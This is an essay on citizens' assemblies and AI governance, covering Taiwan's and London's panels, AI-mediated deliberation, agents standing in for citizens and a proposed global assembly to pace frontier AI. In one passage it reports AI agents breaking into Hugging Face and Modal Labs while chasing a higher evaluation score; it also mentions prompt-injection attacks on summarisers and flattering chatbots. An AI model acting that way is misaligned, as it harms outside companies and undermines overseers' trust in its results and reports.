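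The members presented their recommendations on 3 November, the day after the summit ended, so even a panel that worked this fast was too late to influence what governments agreed there. Their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). The panel could still comment on the summit's outcome, and governments could still consider the proposal for a global body later.

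London's question was much broader than Taiwan's. The London members could choose what mattered about AI and address their recommendations to anyone, which suits a panel that wants to set an agenda. In Taiwan, members rated ready-made proposals about one kind of company, and a regulator could use the ratings almost at once. Neither group had time both to choose the problem and to work out a detailed answer. Four days is hardly enough to decide who would sit on a global body, what powers it would have or why governments would obey it.

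### What a compressed timetable costs

Members in Taiwan had at most an evening to think things over, and that came after they had answered the final survey. The 44 groups chose up to 88 questions, far more than a handful of experts could answer properly in part of an afternoon. Members also had no break between meetings to find extra witnesses, whereas London's panel had three nights between sessions.

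A short timetable also gives more power to the people who write the briefing material. If an hour or two of discussion can move opinion on disclosing algorithms by 27 points, a differently written manual could perhaps have moved it by ten or by 40. Taiwan's organisers tried to limit this risk by having outside scholars review the manual and by printing arguments on both sides. Members rated the manual 8 out of 10, but gave only 7 for whether their groups had covered the important aspects of the topics. The share who trusted the ministry rose by nine points to 68%. Officials will welcome such a result, which is one reason they should not have final approval of the briefing material.

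The organisers also had to summarise the discussion, because members had no time to write a report. After the event, the Ministry of Digital Affairs announced three broad outcomes in *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly*, such as inviting the public to help form AI rules. The three requests that Tang took to the companies in April were more specific. They did not include heavy fines for platforms, though 85.5% of members supported fines, perhaps because fines are a matter for lawmakers. Still, officials chose which results to press, and they did so after the assembly had ended. Members of the Belgian panel, by contrast, approved the text of their own messages.

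The main strength of a short format is attendance. Almost 98% of the people who came to Taiwan's assembly completed both surveys, whereas attendance fell sharply during the East Belgian assembly on inclusive education. Someone with small children or weekend shifts can free up one afternoon far more easily than three weekends, and nobody had to travel to Taiwan's online assembly. London's four days were harder to fit in because they fell within a single working week.

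But going online kept some people out. Only 11.7% of Taiwan's participants had no education beyond high school, and 92.7% needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with the organisers' target of 53.6%. Nobody from the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu took part. The team weighted the results by gender, age and region, which does not correct for education. People who rarely use computers may be among those most easily fooled by fake advertisements, so their absence matters especially on this topic.

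These drawbacks matter less when the question is narrow and officials can reverse the answer. A regulator that wants to know whether people would accept labels on AI-generated videos can learn a good deal in an afternoon, and ask again a year later. Tang planned at least two such assemblies a year. Setting a limit on how much risk AI companies may impose on everyone else would take more than five hours, and even four days would be tight, because members would also have to decide what should happen when experts disagree about the risk.

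### Deliberation or the official response

In Taiwan the official steps took much longer than the discussion. The members talked for an afternoon, the cabinet approved its bill 47 days later, and the law took effect 130 days after the assembly. The gap is smaller if preparation counts as part of the deliberation. The scholars reviewed the manual 46 days before the assembly, so organising it took at least that long, which is about as long as the cabinet took to approve the bill.

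London's panel was faster from start to finish, but nobody was obliged to respond to it. Two weeks after it ended, Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023) pointed to a mention in an environmental charity's account of an event on AI and climate change, and asked readers where else people were using the recommendations. By then the wait for a response had lasted more than three times as long as the panel itself. In May 2024, Davies wrote that the panel had not received the mainstream press coverage its organisers wanted, and that panels need continued advocacy to have an effect.

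Deliberation was therefore the shorter stage in both cases, and shortening it further would have saved very little time. Cutting Taiwan's discussion from five hours to two, for example, would have saved three hours in a process that took almost 16 weeks from the assembly to the vote.

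## Speeding up deliberation with AI: Landemore's three-stage plan

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, wants to use AI on a far larger scale than Taiwan's organisers, who used software to run one afternoon's discussion. Her August 2026 essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes that AI companies ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, and that AI models turn the answers into a draft constitution. People would then discuss the draft and could replace it.

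Landemore agrees with much of the critics' case. If there were a few years available, she would hold in-person discussions in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly and ideally some local referendums. She doubts there is that much time, so she would start with an online consultation, which she calls "the only format fast enough". She thinks only the big AI platforms can reach enough people. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Google's and Meta's assistants have audiences of similar size.

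| Stage | Who talks to whom | Result | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation through AI platforms | Each person answers an AI model | A short interim draft that shows where regions disagree | Within months |
| Online deliberation | People talk to one another live, with AI facilitators | A fuller text that tests the draft and sometimes replaces parts of it | Slower, but meant to fit a short timetable |
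| Citizens' assemblies | People meet locally and nationally, then in a global assembly, with referendums where possible | The global assembly ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier texts | Several years |

The consultation would ask what people want AI to do for them, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. These questions don't depend on what a particular model can do, so a draft that took some months would probably still be current when it was finished.

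The final text would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on chips. But the governments and companies that control the chips would have to impose that penalty, and the constitution is mainly meant to restrain those same governments and companies.

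### The evidence for a mass consultation

Landemore tells Anthropic's chief executive that his own researchers have already proved the first stage can work. She has two projects in mind.

The first is an experiment that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, a written list of principles, and the experimenters wanted to see what would happen if the public wrote one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) reports that they recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a trial without this filter had produced poor data.

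Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

To choose among these, they sorted the participants into two groups by voting pattern. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement with 90% support in both groups scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. One with 99% in one group and 60% in the other scores 0.59, so a large group cannot simply outvote a small one. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score on the list was about 0.72.

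The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the concepts in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories they tested, and was about as good at language and maths as the other model.

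The experiment shows that a company can train a model on principles from the public without making the model worse. But the participants voted on one-line statements without hearing witnesses or answering one another's reasons, so they did not deliberate. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* presents the exercise as an "Alignment Assembly", which suggests more discussion than took place. Huang and colleagues left it to the model to handle conflicts between principles, for example when an honest answer would be unkind. Members of an assembly spend much of their time on such trade-offs.

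Landemore's other example is much bigger. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports on interviews with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages, conducted during one week of December 2025. A version of Claude asked everyone a set list of questions, such as what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and then followed up on the answers. Through these follow-ups, some people who had begun by asking for help with their email turned out to want more time with their families.

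Claude also sorted the answers into categories. The most common hope was to do better work (19%) and the most common worry was unreliable AI (27%). These personal hopes and fears do not show which rules people would accept. Each person spoke only to Claude, so nobody heard another participant's view or had to respond to an objection. The interviews took a week, but the report came out about three months later, so collecting answers is only part of the time a mass consultation takes.

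### How an AI mediator works

In the second stage, AI would have to help people reason with one another. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Google DeepMind researchers tested in 2024 on groups of up to five people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain the steps:

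1. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model, trained on rankings that people gave in earlier rounds, predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, and shows the members the leading drafts.
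5. The members rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, which the members rank again before choosing between the old winner and the new one.

One question took about 15 minutes. Members preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the statements revised after the criticisms gave minority views more weight than that.

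The members never spoke to each other. Tessler and colleagues think this can make people more honest, because they don't have to worry about how they come across, but expect it to build less trust and empathy than a meeting would. Using AI saves little time in a small group, since a human mediator can write a statement in a few minutes. Its main advantage is in large groups, because no human could combine a thousand opinions.

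For a group of 1,000, Tessler and colleagues suggest 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level. But the researchers have not shown that this works, and they warn that a system designed to win approval from large groups may write bland statements. If each level combined ten groups, 100 million people would need eight levels instead of three, and at each level the wording could move further from anything a participant wrote.

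Landemore's second stage has people talking live, so experiments in which an AI joins the conversation are a closer test. Their results are modest. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) tested language models in three-person groups that had to allocate money to charities. Average satisfaction was 4.5 whether groups had no AI, an AI that summarised the discussion or one that followed a set of principles. People also felt about equally heard in all three.

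In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 414 participants had to pick the best candidate in a task with a correct answer. An AI that helped the group as a whole was best at bringing out the facts in favour of the correct candidate. Even so, in half of the groups with this AI, at most one member ended up with all the decisive facts. The task also differs from disagreements about values, which have no correct answer.

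These results don't rule out Landemore's second stage. Even if an AI facilitator leaves people no happier, it could still keep time and encourage quiet members in thousands of groups at once, as the software did in Taiwan's 44 groups. Landemore also points to a 2022 forum that Meta ran with Stanford, where nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality in small online groups. That is far fewer than a billion people, but it is real deliberation among far more people than any assembly can hold.

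### AI agents as stand-ins for citizens

Every stage of Landemore's plan takes people's time. Some researchers expect decisions that come too quickly even for that plan. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes a company whose AI obtains permits for a construction project before the many people the project will displace can respond through democratic means. AI agents representing the residents could negotiate limits at the same speed.

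Such agents would need to know what people value. The paper suggests building on a method in which an AI interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing an answer. Participants then judge which considerations are wiser in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought both the process and the result were fair, even if their own value did not win. That supports the method of collecting values, but the paper does not compare any agent's decisions with a person's, and it describes the whole approach as still mostly theoretical.

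A November study by researchers from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), went further. In it, 746 Americans helped divide a budget among four AI safety priorities in three ways, each on a different topic. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them. In the third, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

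Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Those percentages come from longer questionnaires. On the ten-point ratings above, the agents closed 0.8 points of a 1.5-point gap, or just over half.

These figures all measure how people felt about the process. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, but the researchers did not check whether the agents made the choices the participants would have made. There is reason to expect differences, because people who took part directly changed their preferred budgets by 15.4 percentage points on average, and an interview held beforehand cannot show which arguments would have changed a person's mind.

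The agents were also too agreeable at first. In 1,000 trial discussions on behalf of simulated citizens, they agreed on a policy text at the earliest possible round every time, so the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another. In almost 6,000 further simulations, agents had more influence when told to write longer messages or cooperate less, and their influence also depended on the underlying model. If this also happened in real use, a citizen who knew how to instruct an agent would have more influence than one who did not.

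The most direct comparison with real people is discouraging. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the profiles of 640 imaginary Koreans and asked them eight questions from national surveys. With the main model, the simulated citizens' answers differed from those of real people in the same demographic groups by 29 percentage points on average. The simulations also got the differences between groups wrong. When women supported a policy more than men did, for instance, the simulations were about as likely to show the reverse as to show the same pattern.

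Jang and colleagues then let the agents debate, and between 35% and 50% changed sides. With five of the six models, persuasion seems to explain little of this, because the groups ended up with nearly the same opinions when each agent could see only its own words. The researchers also built agents from the records of 498 people who had answered the first survey for a 2017 deliberative poll on two South Korean nuclear reactors. These agents reproduced neither the real panel's starting opinions nor the way those opinions changed.

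Agents that know their users better might do better than agents with only a profile or a survey record. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, looked for signs of this on a public website where 159 agents had taken part in 140 deliberations. Agents with longer profiles of their users did not write more distinctive opinions. Interviewing the user on the specific topic helped, but that takes time the agent was supposed to save. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote unprompted began with the same four words. The site emailed users every week to encourage them to correct what their agents had said for them, but only eight of 91 ever did.

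For now, agents look more useful for finding arguments before an assembly meets, as Jang and colleagues also recommend, than for voting in its place. When a decision must be made too quickly for people to make it, limits an assembly set beforehand could apply, as Xiyue proposes for emergencies. Such limits are less flexible than an agent, but everybody can read them in advance and see who is responsible for applying them.

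### Landemore's answers to the objections

Landemore herself raises the main objections to her plan, including that AI users are not typical of humanity. In Anthropic's interviews, nearly half the participants came from North America or Western Europe, and only about 2,000 came from sub-Saharan Africa.

A survey of 51,993 Americans by Anthropic (2026) found that about 6% used AI every day both at work and at home. These heavy users worried less than the public about every harm listed in the survey and were much less inclined to want AI development slowed or stopped. Yet 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of the public. A consultation of heavy users could therefore represent the public's views on regulation fairly well but badly misrepresent its views on how fast AI should develop.

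Landemore accepts that a draft from such a group would have limited legitimacy. She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them instead of discarding them. But that correction took generations, and her plan assumes we may have only a few years. Her later stages address the problem better, provided organisers choose participants by lot rather than inviting whoever already uses a chatbot.

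Another objection is that the models doing the summarising have values of their own. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries. Some of the models were more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. She suggests reporting results by region, and having several models work together and recording where they disagree. Reporting by region would help, but using several models may not if they share the same leanings. On Habermolt, the agents that users ran themselves presumably used a wider range of models than the site's own agents, yet the opinions they wrote were just as similar to one another.

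Summaries can also leave out some people's concerns. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of which concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. An AI might file these under "community impact", and readers of the summary would not know they existed. Participants can also attack the system. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) studies attacks in which someone writes a contribution that works as an instruction to the AI, to amplify one view or suppress another.

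The hardest objection to answer is that AI companies would run the consultation on how to govern them. Only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about AI, the lowest figure for any institution in Anthropic's survey. The companies' record is not encouraging either. Landemore advised a 2023 programme in which OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways of consulting the public, and she says it never came close to what the company's reach would allow. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. A small team had written it with help from the model and some outside experts, but without consulting Claude's users.

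Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly and guarantee that companies do not end up owning the process. That may be too late, because the companies would already have written the questions, chosen the models and produced the first draft. The EU's panel on virtual worlds shows how much of the outcome the framing of a question can decide. An independent body could write the questions at the start, keep the raw answers and publish its own summary, while the companies only delivered the questions to their users. Weinberg doubts that public institutions have enough technical staff to supervise such tools, so governments would have to hire more first.

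Finally, the interim draft might become permanent. Landemore expects the slower stages to take over before it "hardens into something unexamined". But nothing in the plan requires anyone to hold them, and they cost far more than the first stage. Her comparison with the Universal Declaration makes this more worrying, because that text gained its authority as people cited it over decades. If companies and governments start to cite the interim draft, a later assembly may find it hard to replace. An expiry date would help. For example, the draft could lapse after two years unless a citizens' assembly had approved or amended it.

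### Which parts of deliberation to speed up

Landemore hopes that human deliberation will correct whatever the models get wrong. Other researchers worry that AI will do people's thinking for them in the later stages too. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* argues that AI should make information easier to get, by translating or by explaining a technical report in plain language, but should not reason about it for people, because those who let AI form their opinions may become worse at forming their own. The paper also warns that chatbots tend to flatter. In experiments, people who talked to a chatbot that agreed with them saw it as unbiased and became more extreme and more certain in their views.

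In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) apply a similar test to particular tools. They approve of live translation and of an AI that points out when a group has not dealt with a strong objection. They object to agents that argue in people's place and to programs that write a consensus for people who have never met. The Habermas Machine, as researchers tested it in 2024, belongs at least partly in the last category, although participants wrote the opinions and criticisms themselves.

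But if only people who have reasoned together may contribute, most of the world will have no say. A shallow consultation of a billion people may also be better than a deep one held too late. For these reasons, Landemore's first stage is defensible, as long as its organisers call it a consultation rather than a deliberation.

Respecting the line need not slow the later stages much. The assemblies in the OECD's data met for fewer than 19 days in 47 weeks. AI could shorten the rest of that time by finding papers that members ask for, translating them and sorting questions for experts, while members kept all their meeting days to listen and argue.

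## Letting the public set the pace of AI: Landemore and Tang's proposal

Assemblies could use AI to work faster, or governments and companies could slow AI down to give assemblies time to work. Landemore and Tang (2026) argue for slowing AI down in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They want a global citizens' assembly to help set the speed of frontier AI, whereas the other replies to the critics take that speed as given.

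### What the companies asked for and promised

OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July 2026. The agents also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. He later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time "to harden" against new capabilities.

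A week after the disclosure, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that 1,134 people signed on the first day, all from companies building frontier models. By 2 August the number was 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to the software developer Willison (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed. The central request was for the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in SayIt's *2026-07-31 Civic Wave*, 2026, a transcript of a talk by Tang). Automated AI development means using AI to build better AI.

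Landemore and Tang describe the letter as a call for Washington to back an international slowdown, which slightly overstates it. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories wanted to be able to slow AI if that ever became necessary. OpenAI's endorsement was just as conditional, since the company expected that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to the statement reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The same post defends preparing early, because unprepared companies and governments may be unable to coordinate when they need to.

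Amodei went further on 12 September, calling for AI models to improve more slowly and promising independent evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic's systems, similar to an employee's. Within hours Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and made the same promise about access. Elon Musk, who owns a rival company, replied, "Dario is right." The promise of access is concrete, but it only helps outsiders see how fast a company is moving and doesn't require the company to slow down.

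President Trump rejected the idea within days. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, though he also said guardrails were possible. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that the administration still opposed a slowdown a month after the two statements. OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence in November, but no agreement to slow down seems to have followed by early December. At METR's latest doubling rate, time horizons would have grown by about 70% in the 12 weeks after Amodei's statement.

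### The stag hunt

Landemore and Tang think the chief executives could not simply agree to slow down, even if all of them wanted to. They see a race between companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials mainly argue against binding rules on the companies by saying that China would win if the United States slowed down. Even Amodei shares some of this fear. Shortly before he signed the July letter, Willison reports, he warned of authoritarian governments building more powerful models than American ones.

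Landemore and Tang use the stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, to explain why a slowdown is still possible. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. If any of them leaves to chase a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will go after the hare. In the AI version, the stag is a frontier that advances slowly enough for people to make it safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country gains by racing ahead.

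People usually compare the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, as Axios did in July. The table gives illustrative payoffs for a company with one rival.

| Game | What the company does | Payoff if the rival slows | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Slows | 4 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Races | 3 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Slows | 4 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Races | 5 | 2 |

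In the stag hunt, a company does best by copying its rival. If the rival slows, the company gets 4 by slowing and 3 by racing. If the rival races, it gets 0 by slowing and 2 by racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both companies race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both slowed. The two games differ only in the payoff for racing when the rival slows.

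Trust can therefore solve a stag hunt but not a prisoner's dilemma. Let p be the chance that the rival slows. With these payoffs, slowing is the better choice in the stag hunt if

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), which means p > 2/3.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation requires p to be greater than 2. A probability can't be greater than 1, so a company would race even if it were certain that its rival had slowed.

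Cooperation in a stag hunt gets harder as the number of players grows. Suppose a company has four rivals and thinks each is 90% likely to keep its word, independently of the others. The chance that all four keep their word is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. That is just under the two thirds the company needs to cooperate, so it would race even though it largely trusts each rival.

### Whether the race is really a stag hunt

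Landemore and Tang choose the stag hunt because they think a temporary lead "might ruin everyone, the leader included". This is a claim about how dangerous AI is, and people who doubt the danger will value the lead more. Trump's remark fits the prisoner's dilemma much better than the stag hunt. If whoever wins AI simply wins, proof that China had slowed down would give the United States a reason to speed up.

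The chief executives' statements don't settle whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma. An executive in one would also call for a general slowdown, since the company gains if rivals believe the call and slow down. Letting outsiders into the company is better evidence, because a company that planned to cheat would have good reason to keep them out. OpenAI's pause in July also shows that a company will sometimes stop training while its rivals continue, although OpenAI had a break-in to deal with and may have lost little by stopping.

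The game can also change over time. If AI begins to do most of the work of improving AI, a lead of a few months could become very hard to close, which would raise its value and turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If another serious incident convinced governments that the leader would suffer too, the value of a lead would fall. Law can also lower that value. In the table, a penalty of two points for racing while the rival slows would turn the prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt. A national government could impose such a penalty on its own companies, but nobody can impose one on both the United States and China.

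### What the assembly would do

Landemore and Tang think AI developers need assurance rather than force to keep to an agreed pace. This requires a way to verify that everyone is complying, and a witness every side trusts. Independent evaluators could do the verifying, but a company's rivals have little reason to trust evaluators the company itself brought in, especially when they test its models against risk thresholds the company wrote. A rival government has even less reason to trust them.

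The proposed witness is a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. The idea builds on *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023), which suggested a global assembly on AI alongside local ones. An assurance mechanism does not force anyone to do anything, so the assembly's power would come from being believed.

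Ordinary people cannot tell from a company's records whether it has secretly trained a larger model, so assembly members would have to rely on evaluators for the facts. The assembly would be most useful if it chose the evaluators and set the limits they check, which would remove both faults that Landemore and Tang find in the present arrangement. Governments have usually given work like this to professional inspectors, such as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI inspectorate could probably monitor the companies just as well, but governments would control it, including two that are competing in the AI race.

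It is much less clear whether Washington and Beijing would believe an assembly. If an assembly of 100 people matched the world's population, about 17 members would come from China and four from the United States, so American officials could easily dismiss the result. They would also ask whether the Chinese members could speak freely, and whether organisers could draw names by lot in China without the government's help. Leaving China out would avoid these questions, but then Chinese officials would have no reason to trust the assembly.

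The assembly also couldn't do anything to a government that ignored it. Landemore and Tang can answer that a stag hunt doesn't require punishment, because no country wants to leave once it is sure the others will stay. That answer is sound only if the game is a stag hunt. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, an honest witness would report that a country was cheating, and the other countries would start racing again.

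### Whether the assembly could start in time

If organisers had begun on 23 September 2026, the day the essay appeared, and taken the average time for a citizens' assembly, including 12 weeks of preparation, they would finish in November 2027. A global assembly would probably take longer, since it needs interpreters and a way to recruit in nearly 200 countries. Landemore doubted in August that there was time for one. Organisers would have some help, since a group called Global Citizens' Assembly supports the citizens' track that Davies and colleagues want beside the UN's AI talks. But that campaign is still far from creating a body that two rival governments trust.

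The proposal is also somewhat circular. The assembly is supposed to give companies the assurance they need to slow down, but AI may have to slow down first to give the assembly time to form. In that case, someone would have to go first without that assurance.

A short trial could make that step easier. A company that stops for a month loses much less to a cheating rival than one that stops for a year. If a short trial raised the payoff for slowing alone from 0 to 1, a company would need to be only 50% sure that its rival would also slow, instead of 67%. Companies could agree to briefly pause one kind of training, let evaluators check the pause and publish the results. An assembly could then decide whether to extend an arrangement that had already worked.

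### The case for slowing AI

The claim that AI should slow down because institutions cannot keep up is easy to confuse with the claim that a citizens' assembly is the right body to decide how much it should slow down. A person can accept either claim and reject the other.

Amodei made a version of the first claim in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, before his September statement. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. He writes that in four years AI models have gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

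In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), a record of an interview with a Japanese broadcaster, Tang welcomes the growth of AI's abilities but worries that society's capacity to check for damage has fallen behind. People had well over a decade to adjust their laws and habits to the internet and social media, but AI gains new abilities every month. Each kind of use also needs its own kind of check, since checking code is different from checking whether a chatbot manipulates people.

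The mismatch between fast-moving AI and slow institutions is a good reason to slow AI down when a mistake would be irreversible, which is the harm Tang worries about most. It is a weaker reason when people can correct a mistake later. Governments could also reduce the mismatch by making institutions faster, for example with shorter deadlines for official responses. That would help with most decisions about AI in schools or offices, but it would not help much if a single model could do lasting damage in its first week.

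### The case against slowing AI

*Let's think about slowing down AI*, an older essay from AI Impacts, sets out to answer several arguments against a slowdown. One is that slowing AI is futile because it would only delay disaster by a few years. Another is that it would require convincing too many people, starting with AI professors. The employees' letter weakens this second argument, since more than 1,300 people who build frontier AI now want the means to slow it.

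Improve the News' *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* reports a newer argument from critics, that a pause is dangerous because people need hands-on experience with AI to learn to defend against its misuse. This is partly true, as the industry learned things from OpenAI's break-in that no committee had told it. But security teams can keep learning from existing models during a pause, and they would have more time to fix what they found.

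Delay also harms people whom AI would have helped. If faster progress would bring forward a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, a six-month delay would lose 50,000 lives. The same delay might also reduce the chance of an accident that kills 100 million people. Cutting that chance by one in a thousand would save 100,000 lives on average, twice the number lost, but cutting it by one in ten thousand would save only 10,000, a fifth of the number lost. Nobody can yet estimate such risks well enough to tell which case is closer to the truth. Even perfect estimates wouldn't settle whether it is right to let some people die waiting for the treatment in order to protect others.

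Tang answers that not everything has to slow down, and compares AI to transport, which ranges from bicycles to rockets. Tang thinks translation and other uses known to be safe should speed up, and that developers should move computing power to them from systems that nobody understands. This would considerably reduce the benefits lost to delay, if developers could separate the safe uses from the rest. But today's frontier models are general, and the same model may translate a letter and find a weakness in a bank's software. Tang therefore wants developers to train models for particular purposes, such as protein folding, because outsiders can check those more easily. Delay would then mainly hold back uses that need a general model, and nobody knows how many of those are valuable.

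Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI frontier models as America's new frontier*, objects to the idea that people should need permission to advance. He accuses the AI safety establishment of "already printing the permission slips". His complaint is partly about who decides, so it applies to companies and regulators as much as to an assembly.

### Who should decide the pace

At present a few executives and officials set the pace of AI. Altman recently said the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", and Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, points out that nobody elected him to make that choice. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* would let an assembly judge how much harm to accept, but not whether a particular model is too dangerous to train. The pace of AI depends on both decisions, so under this division an assembly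 could only partly set it.

*Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, by the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an American group that campaigns for smaller government, rejects a collective decision altogether. Because people disagree and a public policy can give only one answer, the group would leave most questions to families, churches and private businesses. That works well for someone deciding whether to use a chatbot, but not for deciding how fast frontier AI is developed, because a family that wants no part in the race would still suffer from an accident.

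Polls suggest that many Americans want AI to slow down, but polls are a poor substitute for a decision. In five national polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each pollster worded the question differently. A September poll of voters put the figure at half, according to Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*. Austin cites another in which 63% favoured a pause, but the question covered both AI development and the building of data centres. Pethokoukis thinks most people who oppose data centres do so because of the electricity, land and water they use. If he is right, some of the 63% may care little about how fast models improve. Frazier (2026), introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that polls give only broad indicators of what people think of different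 proposals. An assembly could find out what people want to slow, for how long, and what they would give up for it.

An elected parliament could do this too, and voters can remove its members. Austin wants AI governance to be representative, transparent and accountable. An assembly chosen by lot does well on representation and can do well on transparency, but nobody can vote its members out. *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on small, temporary groups chosen by lot, and argues for studying the lasting publics that shape how people act together. A global assembly is especially open to this criticism, because few people would know a member or feel that the decision was theirs. If it asked for a slowdown and prices rose or a promised medicine came late, it would have no party or movement to defend it.

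The case for slowing some frontier development is therefore stronger than the case for letting a global assembly decide whether to do so. National assemblies would be easier to set up, and each would report to a parliament that could act on its advice. They could not serve as a common witness for the US and Chinese governments, but they could tell each government what its own people would accept in a deal.

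While an assembly is still meeting, opponents of AI gain by dragging out the meetings if development has to wait for the decision, and companies gain from any delay if development continues. A pause with a fixed end date would limit both incentives. Members would probably do better to set conditions than a speed. For instance, they could require that no company start a larger automated training run until outside evaluators can test the last one. Such a rule would slow AI when testing falls behind and let it speed up when testing improves, so members would not have to meet every time a new model appeared.
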